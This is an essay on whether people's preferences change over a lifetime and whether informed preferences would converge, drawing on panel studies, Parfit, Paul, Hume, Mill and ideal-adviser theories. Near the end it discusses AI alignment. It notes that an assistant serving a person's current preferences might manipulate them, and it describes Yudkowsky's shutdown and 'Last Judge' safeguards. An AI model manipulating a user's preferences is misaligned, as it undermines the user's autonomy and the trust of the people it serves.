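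The pattern also appeared in what people would pay for concert tickets. They offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago perform now. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to satisfy their present tastes. That may be right, but people who expected ticket prices to rise 5 per cent a year could give the same answers without misjudging how much their tastes will change.

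The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, objected that the main studies contained no data on how much anyone had actually changed. People may exaggerate their past change rather than underestimate their future change. In personality research, people often remember changing more than their scores did, which gives some reason to suspect exaggeration. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a panel study that had followed one group of people for about ten years, but that study had measured personality differently.

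Accurate forecasters could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone is equally likely to become two points more or two points less outgoing over ten years. If we ask people to fill in a questionnaire as their future selves, their best guess is their present score, so they predict no change. Ten years later, everyone has changed by two points.

A similar issue came up in a later dispute about how well people predict their life satisfaction. In a study of American adults, Harris and Busseri (2019) found that most people predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied using the same panel. Busseri and Harris (2020) answered that the two teams disagreed because one had measured the direction of change and the other only its size. Life satisfaction is not a preference, so the dispute provides little evidence about how much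 people's tastes change.

### Divided Germany and shoppers who moved

To find out whether experience *causes* preferences to change, researchers look for people who had different experiences for reasons unrelated to their tastes. The division of Germany created two such groups. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compares what East and West Germans said in 1997 and 2002 about whether the state should provide for people who were unemployed, sick or old.

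East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, even after economists allowed for differences in income and other circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. East Germans' views moved towards West Germans' after reunification, and the economists estimated that the gap would take one or two generations to close.

*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann, 2020) showed that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed in many ways before the Second World War. About a fifth of East Germany's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample. Communism may therefore have caused less of the gap than it seems, though these earlier differences don't easily explain why views converged after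 1990.

Even if communism caused the whole gap, East Germans might not have different tastes. A worker trained for a planned economy has more reason to want unemployment support, and his current income may not fully reflect his risk of unemployment. In Stigler and Becker's terms, he has less useful capital. Beliefs may matter too, since East Germans were more likely to think that success depends on social conditions rather than individual effort. To show a change of taste, we would need to find that East Germans wanted more state support than West Germans with the same prospects and the same beliefs about what determines success. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's controls partly account for these differences, but survey questions about who should pay for pensions can't completely separate tastes from prospects and beliefs.

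*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow, 2012) examines the shopping records of about 38,000 American households, some of whose members had moved between states. The most popular brands of everyday goods differ from state to state. When people moved, their purchases immediately shifted about 60 per cent of the way from the buying habits of their old state to those of their new one. The remaining gap closed so slowly that half of it was still there after twenty years.

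For example, suppose one brand of coffee has 60 per cent of sales in the state some shoppers leave and 20 per cent in the state they move to. The movers would soon buy it about 36 per cent of the time, and after twenty years they would still buy it about 28 per cent of the time. The immediate drop mostly reflects prices, advertising and what the shops stock. The remaining difference between the movers and their new neighbours comes from the movers' past.

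Bronnenberg and colleagues treat past purchases as building up a stock, much like consumption capital. But it is hard to see what skill a coffee drinker gains that works for only one brand. She may like the flavour she is used to, or she may trust the old brand to be better. Blind tastings could help separate these explanations. If movers still preferred their old brand without seeing the label, a taste for its flavour would be more likely, and if the preference disappeared, it probably depended on their beliefs or feelings about the brand.

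### How long different preferences last

The evidence is much stronger for some preferences than for others.

| Preference | What seems to happen | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | Adults roughly keep their places over several years, less so over decades, and become more cautious on average | Fairly high |
| Choices between gambles | Answers vary a great deal, mostly from noise | Low confidence about any underlying change |
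| Patience and generosity | Some survey answers stay stable for years, while results from experiments vary widely | Low to moderate |
| Social and political attitudes | Most adults change little over periods from four years to a few decades | High for the five countries studied |
| Brands of everyday goods | Effects of past surroundings last for decades | High that experience matters, low that it changes taste itself |

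Preferences and values that are stable in adulthood may have changed a great deal earlier in life. Kiley and Vaisey's respondents were at least 18, and many of their views may have settled before then. Nora hated olives at ten and loved them at thirty. If most of that change happened in her teens, a panel of adults could miss it.

Adults' preferences may also be stable partly because their surroundings are. Most people in a panel study don't move to a new country or see their economic system collapse between interviews. The East Germans and the American movers did face large changes, and they adapted slowly. Their old preferences persisted, but seem to have come partly from where they had lived. A preference formed by experience can therefore last for decades.

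## Changes of preference with no shared standard to judge them

Surveys that follow people for decades can show that someone's answers changed permanently, but not whether the old or new answers are mistaken. A woman who wanted adventure at twenty-five may want security at forty-five because she has learned the drawbacks of adventure. She may also have learned nothing relevant and simply care about different things. In that case, both answers are sincere, and there may be no standard for deciding which one reflects her true preferences.

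### Four steps against a fixed target

The case against a fixed target goes like this:

1. If a person has one true ranking throughout her life, then whenever her earlier and later preferences conflict, at least one of them gets that ranking wrong.
2. A preference can be wrong in this way only by a standard that applies to her at both times, such as the facts, sound reasoning or a deeper want that she never loses.
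3. After some changes she is no better informed and reasons no better than before, and she has no deeper want that decides between the old preference and the new one.
4. In those cases neither preference is a mistake about the other, so there is no single true ranking to find.

The first step applies only to preferences that really conflict, and many don't. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. Nora's dislike of olives at ten was probably similar, since she was refusing them at that supper and had no view about what a woman of thirty should eat. The harder cases are desires about the future that people hold whether or not they expect to keep them.

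One could object to the second step by saying that some ideals are better justified than others, whatever anyone wants, a possibility Parfit takes seriously. But we would then be looking for the truth about what is valuable, and a person's preferences would be at best evidence of it.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which requires a clear idea of what it means to be well informed. Harsanyi's informed preferences are those people would have if they had full information and made full use of it. Richard Arneson's similar test, as the philosopher Voorhoeve reports, also requires ideally long deliberation in a calm mood, without errors of reasoning. Arneson was writing about welfare, so he counted only the preferences people have on their own behalf. Several of the cases below also involve preferences about other people, so the test has to cover those too.

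### A socialist who expects to change his mind

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he asks her to let him revoke it.

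People often have good reason to bind themselves in this way. A smoker may ask a friend never to give him cigarettes, and Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Parfit sets such cases aside because addiction and extraordinary temptation impair people's judgement, whereas we can suppose that the middle-aged Russian thinks clearly. The example supports the third step only if we also suppose that he hasn't learned anything important, such as that similar gifts had harmed peasants elsewhere. On that assumption, he passes Arneson's test at both ages but wants opposite things done with the same land.

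Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, which they should obey. But Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly see herself as bound to the young man she married, as if her husband were now someone else. The argument against a fixed target doesn't depend on this view of personal identity, because even if the husband is the same person throughout, he has given two well-informed answers.

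In Parfit's first published version of the example, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man asks his wife to regard the older man "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, this becomes "only as his corrupted later self". To call the older man corrupted is to judge the change by the young man's standard. The older man might describe the same change as growing up. In studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes, people regarded a change in themselves as more drastic if it was for the worse or if they didn't want it. Someone's feeling that he would become a different person may therefore partly express his disapproval.

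The young man might instead defer to his older self because he thinks people grow wiser. Parfit answers that if the young man thought a particular future opinion would be better justified, he would in effect already hold it. If he expects to become less wise, he will keep his present ideals. Either way, he relies on his present judgement. Parfit sees no general reason to expect improvement rather than decline, and mentions poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

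Parfit also gives an example from his own life in which his desires changed but, unlike the Russian, he did not change his mind. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire without coming to think poetry any less worthwhile. He explains that people can care strongly about only a few of the many things worth caring about, and that their concern can move from one to another without any change in how worthwhile they think each is. His younger and older selves could therefore agree about every fact and value and still want different lives.

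### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if she learns from it what something is like and could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes her deeply, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) argues that having a first child is both for most people.

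Paul's main argument starts from the claim that a rational choice requires at least a rough value for each outcome. People deciding whether to have a child usually base that value on what they think parenthood would be like for them. Paul holds that they can't know this beforehand, just as someone who has always lived in a black-and-white room can't know what it is like to see red. They therefore have no rational basis for the values they assign. Choosing to stay childless on this basis is no more rational, because it requires the same comparison.

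Parenthood can change a person's preferences even when she already knows what it will be like. If it only removed ignorance, it would be a case of learning, and the parent's preferences would count as better informed. Some of Paul's critics, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think people can learn a good deal about parenthood in advance by looking after a much younger sibling, watching friends become parents or using their imagination. Suppose they are right, and a woman correctly foresees that she will care less about her career once she has a child. Foreseeing this doesn't settle whether she should plan for the career she wants now or the life she will want later. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) notes that a personally transformative experience changes a person's utility function but need not teach her anything new. She then has to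 decide, as the philosopher Bykvist puts it, whether to consult the self that exists before the change or the one it creates.

Full information may not help a woman decide whether to have a child. If it includes what it is like to love her own child, she may be unable to take it in without coming to love a child, and her "informed" preferences would then be a parent's preferences. A woman who remains childless also learns what that life is like, which a parent never does.

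*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had. This preference is especially hard to trace back to an earlier one, because nobody could have had it before the child existed. If the mother had conceived a month later, she would probably have had a different child and preferred that one just as firmly. In either case, her preference would exist only because that child was born.

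Paul grants that parenthood doesn't transform everyone personally. The example shows what can happen to a person's preferences, not what always does.

### Grapes out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says they are sour. Jon Elster took the fable as the model for adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to what is available or familiar. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good society if people stop wanting what they can't have.

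Aesop's fox still likes sweet grapes but has falsely persuaded himself that these aren't sweet, so his informed preference is to eat them. In a version of the story where his taste changes, he would know the grapes are sweet and no longer want them. We could test for this change by lowering the vine. If he eats the grapes, his old taste was still there or soon came back. If he walks past them all summer, he has probably stopped wanting them.

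Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the same concern about people who live with few opportunities. Suppose a woman whose family never let her go to school says she doesn't want to learn to read. She may be afraid to say otherwise, or may think reading is useless. If so, safety and information would reveal a different preference. But if she still didn't want to learn after a year in which she was safe, knew what reading could do for her and had a free teacher next door, we would have little reason to think she secretly wanted to. Her family would still have wronged her, which is a reason to give her every chance to change her mind but isn't evidence about what she wants now.

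People can also adapt to a loss in ways that others admire. Someone who goes blind may build a life around music and touch that she would not now exchange for her old one. Her preference adjusted to what was available, much as the preference of the woman who can't read did, so anyone who trusts the blind woman's preference more is probably relying on a view about which lives are good.

### Working toward a value not yet held

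Some people set out to change what they care about, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. As Ammann explains in *Premise one* (2023), Callard's aspirant acts on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a value she can only partly appreciate so far. In Callard's words, she has an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". For example, someone might work through a course of haute cuisine because she suspects there is something in it to enjoy, though most of it still tastes odd to her.

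This need not conflict with Parfit's claim that anyone who expects to hold a better view already holds it, because his claim was about judgements. Someone who aspires to love poetry can already agree with her future self that it is worth loving but not yet love it, like the listener who wants to love fugues and is bored by them.

Aspiration therefore comes closer than the other cases to having a shared standard. The aspirant regards her present indifference to poetry as a shortcoming, and if all goes well she will still think so later. But the standard is vague, because she can't yet say what she hopes to find in it. With one teacher she might come to love sonnets and find free verse lazy, and with another the reverse. She could count either result as success, so her original aim doesn't settle which is her true taste.

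| Case | Was the change planned? | Attitude beforehand | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian heir | Foreseen but not planned | Resisted it | Time, and perhaps wealth |
| Would-be poet | No | Wanted to be a poet whatever he later preferred | Other interests |
| New parent | Often the child was, but not every new preference | Anything from hope to dread | A new relationship |
| Fox | No, and he may not have noticed it | None | Deprivation |
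| Aspirant | Yes | Welcomed it | Opportunity and practice |

These differences affect how we should treat people. If someone planned a change, we have less reason to protect her from it, and if deprivation caused it, someone may owe her a remedy. But we can't use these differences to decide which preference is correct, because a person can resist a change that makes her wiser or carefully plan one that makes her cruel.

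### Whether only the means change

The main reply is that people's deep wants stay fixed and only their views about how to satisfy them change. In Ammann's example, someone loses interest in a yellow box when she learns that the chocolates in it are gone, though she likes chocolate as much as ever. Perhaps every change of values is like this. If Garry comes to love poetry, he may only have found a new way to get pleasure, which he wanted all along.

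Ammann separates two versions of this reply. In the first, fundamental values are harder to change than shallow ones, as hunger outlasts a fondness for particular foods. That is plausible, but it allows for genuine change. In the second, fundamental values never change and everything else serves them. Ammann objects to this second version, much as critics objected to Stigler and Becker, that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change. She adds that knowing Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help us predict whether he will come to like jazz.

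Her objection is fair when the deep value is as vague as pleasure or utility, but a more specific claim can be tested. If someone wants the yellow box only for the chocolates, her interest should return when we refill it. If Garry values poetry only for the pleasure, he should be willing to swap it for any hobby that gives him slightly more. And if a mother loves her baby only as a means to happiness, she should consider exchanging him for a baby who would make her happier. Most mothers would be appalled by the idea. A defender could then say that she had always wanted a bond that rules out such exchanges. But if the defender can choose the deep value after hearing her answer, no answer could count against the reply, which is then true by definition.

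Ammann's arguments for genuine change also have weaknesses. Her test is whether a person's values could have developed differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps the peace, so Ammann concludes that the child didn't already have the adult's values in some hidden form. That seems right, but the pacifist and the supporter of a strong state may share the same hatred of violence and disagree only about what prevents it. Stigler and Becker's theory also lets people with identical tastes develop differently, as the two sisters did with jazz and opera.

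Ammann also argues that people meet situations too new for them to have a view on, so they must form new values. But an old value can often apply to a new situation. Someone who wants animals not to suffer can form a view about a species she has never heard of as soon as she learns that it feels pain.

A reader of Ammann's series on LessWrong defended the fixed-values side, arguing that the values we really endorse are the ones we don't want to change. According to this reader, what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values, which people hold as means to something else. For example, our ideas about how to organise society should change over time, but only in line with our fixed values about such changes.

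Parfit's Russian is a problem for this view. He regards his socialism as essential to him and doesn't want it to change, so it looks like one of his real values, yet it fades. The reader accepts that people's values drift and that people are often confused about them. The claim then becomes advice to work out one's deepest values and protect them. The young Russian tried to do that, and the older man could follow the same advice by protecting the values he has now.

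### Wants about wants

Another reply is that second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want, supply the stable standard. This works for Jack, the smoker who wants to be rid of his craving. As long as he keeps wanting that, he has a standard by which to judge his desire for the next cigarette.

Appealing to second-order preferences doesn't work for the Russian if those preferences change as well. At twenty-five he wants to go on wanting to give the land away, and at fifty he may be glad that he no longer does. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* notes that people may have different higher-order preferences before and after a transformative experience. A third-order preference about which second-order preferences to have might change too, and many people probably don't have one.

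A very general principle might survive a change in values. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. At both ages he might accept the principle "Live in the life-style of your choice", and under that principle he should keep a respectable career open. Parfit replies that this asks the young man to treat his ideals as mere preferences. If he thinks his future values are worthless, he can't consistently give them equal weight in his plans. The principle may suit someone who expects to exchange parties for gardening, but a socialist who expects to become a contented landlord would have to stop taking his socialism seriously to accept it.

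### Informed preferences and genuine value change

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, ask what an AI assistant should aim for if it serves the same person for years. They distinguish two kinds of preference change. In the first, a person's preferences change because she learns facts, discovers what she enjoys or thinks harder about what she values. The assistant could then aim for her informed preferences.

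In the second kind, genuine value change, her informed preferences themselves change through drift, her own decision or transformation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same problem for preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. They say the new preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the old ones, so the assistant can't choose between them by aiming at informed preferences. Serving her current preferences might lead it to manipulate them, and weighing her earlier and later selves against each other would require a rule for setting the weights.

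The distinction is sound, but it will often be hard to apply. A new parent learns a lot and changes what she wants in the same few weeks, and it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the learning. Discovering what one enjoys is also less clearly a kind of learning than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, since repeated tasting might create the enjoyment.

### Cases that resist the replies

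The example of the Russian withstands every reply only if we assume that he learned nothing relevant in twenty-five years, that no deeper want lay behind both his socialism and his later wish to keep the land, and that he doesn't regret the change. No observer of a real landowner could be sure of all this. The example of a woman who still doesn't want to read after years of safety and free lessons needs similar assumptions.

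Parfit lost his boyhood wish to be a poet, but his opinion of poetry stayed the same, so we don't need new information about poetry to explain the change. One could say that he always wanted some absorbing work and merely found another kind, but as a boy he wanted to be a poet even if he later came to prefer something else.

A parent's preference for her own child is even harder to reconcile with the view that preferences are fixed. Many parents always wanted to love whatever child they had, so a defender of that view can say that their underlying preference never changed. But this wouldn't explain the preference of a woman who wanted no children, hoped never to want them, had a child by accident and now wouldn't undo it for anything, yet would also have been content if she had stayed childless. Someone who knew everything about her before the pregnancy could perhaps have predicted that she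 would love the child, but wouldn't have found that she already wanted to.

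## Whether informed people's preferences would converge on one ideal

Parfit's Russian heir was well informed at twenty-five and at fifty, and wanted opposite things. Someone who believes in a single ideal could answer that he wasn't well informed enough at either age, and that with much more experience and reflection he, his wife and the peasants would all come to want the same thing. This claim, called convergence, differs from the 1977 claim that tastes are already alike, because people could start with very different tastes and still end up with the same ones.

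Suppose Nora and her brother spend decades tasting every food there is and thinking about what they have tasted. They might agree on one ranking, or they might each settle on a different one, which would be stable disagreement. It is also possible that one of them would never settle, however long they went on, and then there would be no stable end point. A learner that used one target for both of them would need them to agree, but a learner that served only Nora would just need her ranking to settle.

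### Hume's practised judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), wanted to explain how one taste in poetry could be better than another if beauty exists only in the reader's mind. He answered that the joint verdict of good critics sets the standard. A good critic has good sense, long practice with the art, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice for or against the author. She also has what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. He thought such critics were rare.

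Hume expected good critics to agree because human minds have the same basic structure. He thought some qualities naturally please us, and when they failed to please someone, Hume looked for a fault in that person, much as we distrust the palate of a man with a fever. His evidence was Homer, whose poems had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased readers in Paris and London, despite changes in religion, government and language.

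This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of those later readers had learned at school that Homer was great. Hume also thought that ranking John Bunyan with Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a pond as big as the ocean. Far more people now read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* than Addison's essays. Hume could argue that prejudice caused the mistake, but if so, a whole generation of practised critics can share a prejudice without noticing.

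Critics of Hume often accuse him of arguing in a circle. If good critics are people who admire good books, and good books are the ones that good critics admire, the critics will agree by definition. Hume comes close to this when he says that the best way to test someone's delicacy is with works that many nations and ages have approved. But he also says that whether a person has good sense and no prejudice is a question of fact, and he borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show how we might check. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

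The key proves, without relying on a critic's judgment, that the two men could taste things that others missed. It doesn't prove that a hint of leather makes wine worse, since another taster might detect the leather just as easily and like it. To conclude that such tasters would share preferences, Hume has to assume that people who notice the same things will feel the same about them, and he doesn't think they always do. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one reader prefers comedy while another prefers tragedy. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them. He therefore expected people to agree about which books are good but to keep disagreeing about which they like most.

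Where experts do agree, it may be partly because people who dislike an art seldom practise it for long. If 100 people start a wine course and only the 40 who enjoy it most are still tasting ten years later, those 40 may agree about a great deal, but we can infer little from this about what the other 60 would have come to like had they continued.

### Mill's test for better pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. He expected them to choose pleasures that use their higher faculties, since few people would agree to become a fool or an animal even if promised all the pleasures of one. If the judges disagreed, the majority would decide, so the test can rank two pleasures even when the judges' preferences do not converge.

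Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed poetry give it up for idler pleasures. He explained that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily without use, and he doubted that anyone who could still enjoy both kinds of pleasure equally had ever calmly chosen the lower kind. Suppose that 70 of 100 people who know both poetry and card games prefer poetry. If we exclude the other 30 as no longer able to enjoy poetry, just because they prefer cards, the remaining judges will be unanimous. The same method would produce unanimity even if only seven people preferred poetry. To avoid this circular reasoning, we would have to test separately whether the 30 can still enjoy poetry, and count them as dissenters if they can.

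Mill also wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. But it isn't obvious that Socrates knows the fool's side. He may remember being ignorant, or spend an afternoon at the races, but he can't enjoy the races the way he would if he had never wondered whether there was anything better to do.

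### Ideal advisers

Some twentieth-century philosophers replaced the panel of judges with a better-informed version of the person herself. According to these full information accounts, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, both intellectually and in imagination, her situation and the different ways her life could go. These accounts resemble Harsanyi's informed preferences, but their defenders say more about how the information is supposed to work.

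Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy. A man who has hated the sea since he nearly drowned at five might lose his dislike after enough calm thought about how shallow the local bay is. Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. The difference matters because someone who knew every restaurant in town would have no use for a guidebook, but she might still advise her actual, less informed self to buy one.

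These accounts appeal partly because they tie a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should care about her own good if it could have nothing to do with what motivates her. But this tie to motives also gives us little reason to expect convergence, since an adviser who starts from Nora's motives may give different advice from one who starts from her brother's.

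Whether we should expect informed people to want the same things depends partly on why their desires matter. A passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two possibilities. Informed desires might track independent truths about what people have reason to do, in which case they should match, just as good thermometers give the same reading in the same bath. Or the desires might themselves make things good for the person who has them. Most defenders of full information accounts hold the second view, which doesn't require two people's informed desires to match.

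Michael Smith made the stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has reason to do whatever her fully rational self would want her to do in her situation. He also thought reasons are the same for everyone, so if two people disagree about what someone in a given situation has reason to do, at least one of them is wrong. Both of these can be true only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in that situation. Smith admitted that they might not, in which case there would be no reasons of the kind he described, but he was encouraged by how often moral argument brings people to agree.

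Smith's convergence allows people to have different tastes, because a person's likes and dislikes can be part of her situation. Fully rational people could all agree that wine lovers should go to the wine bar and beer drinkers to the pub, even if they still differed in which drink they liked.

Sobel disputed Smith's claim in a 1999 paper. The main difficulty is explaining why rationality would make people's preferences converge. Philosophers sometimes imagine a Caligula who wants other people to suffer, knows all the facts and is perfectly consistent. Smith can call him irrational, but must then identify a mistake other than wanting the wrong things, or the argument is circular, as with Hume's critics. People also differ in how they make their own views consistent. When an intuition conflicts with a simple principle, some give up the intuition and others the principle, so reflection may drive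 apart people who started with the same conflicting intuitions.

### How much one adviser can know

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that even one person could have the single informed point of view that these accounts require. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes this ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all the viewpoints a person would have in her different possible lives. But what someone can appreciate depends on what she is like. The informed adviser may have to be shy to know what a quiet life is worth to a shy woman and bold to know what politics is worth to a bold one, and she may not be able to be both at once.

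In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considered how an adviser might learn about different lives. Reading reports wouldn't be enough, because many experiences can't be conveyed to people who haven't had them. She could live the lives one after another, but a woman who remembers ten years in Paris can't find out what it is like to spend a lifetime in a village and never imagine leaving. If we wiped her memory before each life and restored all the memories at the end, she would have several sets of memories, each with its own way of judging the others, and the account doesn't specify which should prevail. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's objection that the limitations we remove from the ideal adviser "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

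Rosati also doubted that such an adviser's wishes would have any authority over the actual person. Someone may have ideals that conflict with her present motives, and according to Rosati the account leaves out these ideals because it identifies the person with her present motives. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. That seems right for Jack the smoker, whose wish to quit is as much his own as his craving. But Beaulieu's reply doesn't explain how one adviser could take in all the lives Jack might lead.

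A more modest defence is that an informed preference doesn't require knowing everything. To choose between two jobs, it may be enough to know what each would be like after a year. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend the first job and others the second, we could leave the jobs unranked. This keeps the idea of informed preference usable for many everyday choices, but it gives up the complete ranking that a utility function requires.

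### The same experiences in a different order

Even if someone could remember every relevant experience, her final ranking might depend on which came first. Suppose a woman who knows little about music rates both opera and jazz 5 out of 10, then spends a season listening to each. Whichever she hears first gains 4 points. The other gains only 2, because by then she judges it partly by standards she learned from the first. She ends up rating opera 9 and jazz 7 if she starts with opera, and the reverse if she starts with jazz.

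| Sequence | Opera | Jazz | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera, then jazz | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Opera above jazz |
| Jazz, then opera | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Jazz above opera |

She hears the same performances in both cases and forgets nothing, so we can't say one version of her is better informed. We could average the two results to get 8 for each, but then her "ideal" ranking would be indifferent between them, and she isn't indifferent in either case. Ten kinds of experience could come in 3,628,800 different orders.

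Hume thought critics needed the kind of comparison that the first season makes possible, so its effect may not be a bias that an ideal listener would lack. He says that only someone familiar with superior beauties would find a common ballad harsh. If the ability to judge comes from comparing, it is hard to remove the influence of earlier experiences without removing the ability too.

The effect might also fade. If each further pair of seasons halved the gap between her ratings, it would shrink from 2 points to 1 and then to a half, and in the long run the order wouldn't matter. We could then reasonably treat the long-run ranking as her informed preference. But if she chose her own concerts after the first two seasons, she would probably go to more of what she already preferred, and the gap might grow, as it did for the two sisters who shared a taste and grew up with different music.

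### Extrapolating everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idealisation to all of humanity. He wanted to give a very powerful AI system a goal without letting its programmers impose their own morality. He uses "volition" to mean what someone would want if she were not mistaken. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B.

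Yudkowsky's system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would also model how they would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together", since people don't form their values alone. The system would then act on the wishes that the extrapolated people strongly shared. Another LessWrong page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes his explanation that "coherent" means the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, not that those wishes will agree.

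Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which extrapolating a person's wishes can go badly. Spread means the result is unpredictable, because she could turn out to want any of several things. Muddle means her wishes defeat themselves, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and complain about not having one if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. He proposes that if extrapolated people diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. If the results are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down, so that the failure is visible and harmless.

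Under the rules Yudkowsky first proposed, preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand now, the system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt whether these rules should be built in from the start, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the first design with a better one.

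He didn't require unanimity. A confident prediction that about 80 per cent of extrapolated people would agree might be enough to choose the system's successor. He admits that this 80 per cent might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. The main safeguard he discusses is a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the system off, but couldn't change the outcome.

Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are designing such a system and know they might be wrong. He thinks he and they would give each other the same advice, to include everyone and extrapolate far enough for people to outgrow their errors. They would expect humanity to end up Muslim, and he presumably wouldn't. Opponents can therefore accept the same procedure because each side expects the result to match its own views. Their agreement on the procedure isn't evidence that the extrapolation would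 converge.

Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. He also thought that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he would accept any that gave people a good world to live in. His proposal requires enough agreement to act on, but it doesn't require everyone's preferences to converge on one ideal.

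### Values that grow out of conventions

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the search for one ideal. They trace much thinking about AI safety to an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree under good enough conditions. They propose to drop this axiom and treat disagreement as permanent, much as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write in their own names.

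Leibo and colleagues think people take their values from the conventions and institutions around them, which keep changing. A person can't easily tell which of her community's rules are essential for cooperation and which are local habits, because her neighbours punish her for breaking either. Thinking harder may not help much. Leibo and colleagues cite research on foraging societies in which people depend on inherited techniques without understanding why they work, and they argue that the rules of a complex modern society must be at least as hard to understand.

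They add that communities have different standards for what counts as a good argument or sufficient evidence. This is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky than disagreement about what to want, because whoever extrapolates "what people would want if they knew more" has to decide what counts as knowing. The objection matters little in Fred's case, since he will find the diamond in box B wherever he grew up. It matters more if the question is how to treat the dying, and one community settles it by experiment while another asks its elders.

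Leibo and colleagues are less fair to Yudkowsky when they present his proposal as part of the search for one true set of values. He expected some people's idealised wishes to diverge and planned for that. But he did give people's idealised wishes priority over their actual ones, and Leibo and colleagues worry that this could be used to dismiss anyone whose values don't fit the chosen ideal.

People who seem to agree on an ideal may also mean different things by it. Leibo and colleagues point out that people may understand fairness as equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. Hume had noticed the same problem with "virtue". Everyone praises virtue because the word implies praise, so their agreement shows only that they know what the word means.

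If values come from conventions, they could converge, stay different or keep changing without end. Trade, migration and shared media could make conventions more alike, and people might then agree without having discovered anything. Conventions could also keep changing, and people's values with them. The account of Leibo and colleagues is a reason not to assume agreement, but we can't tell from it whether to expect lasting differences or endless change.

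### Evidence for each outcome

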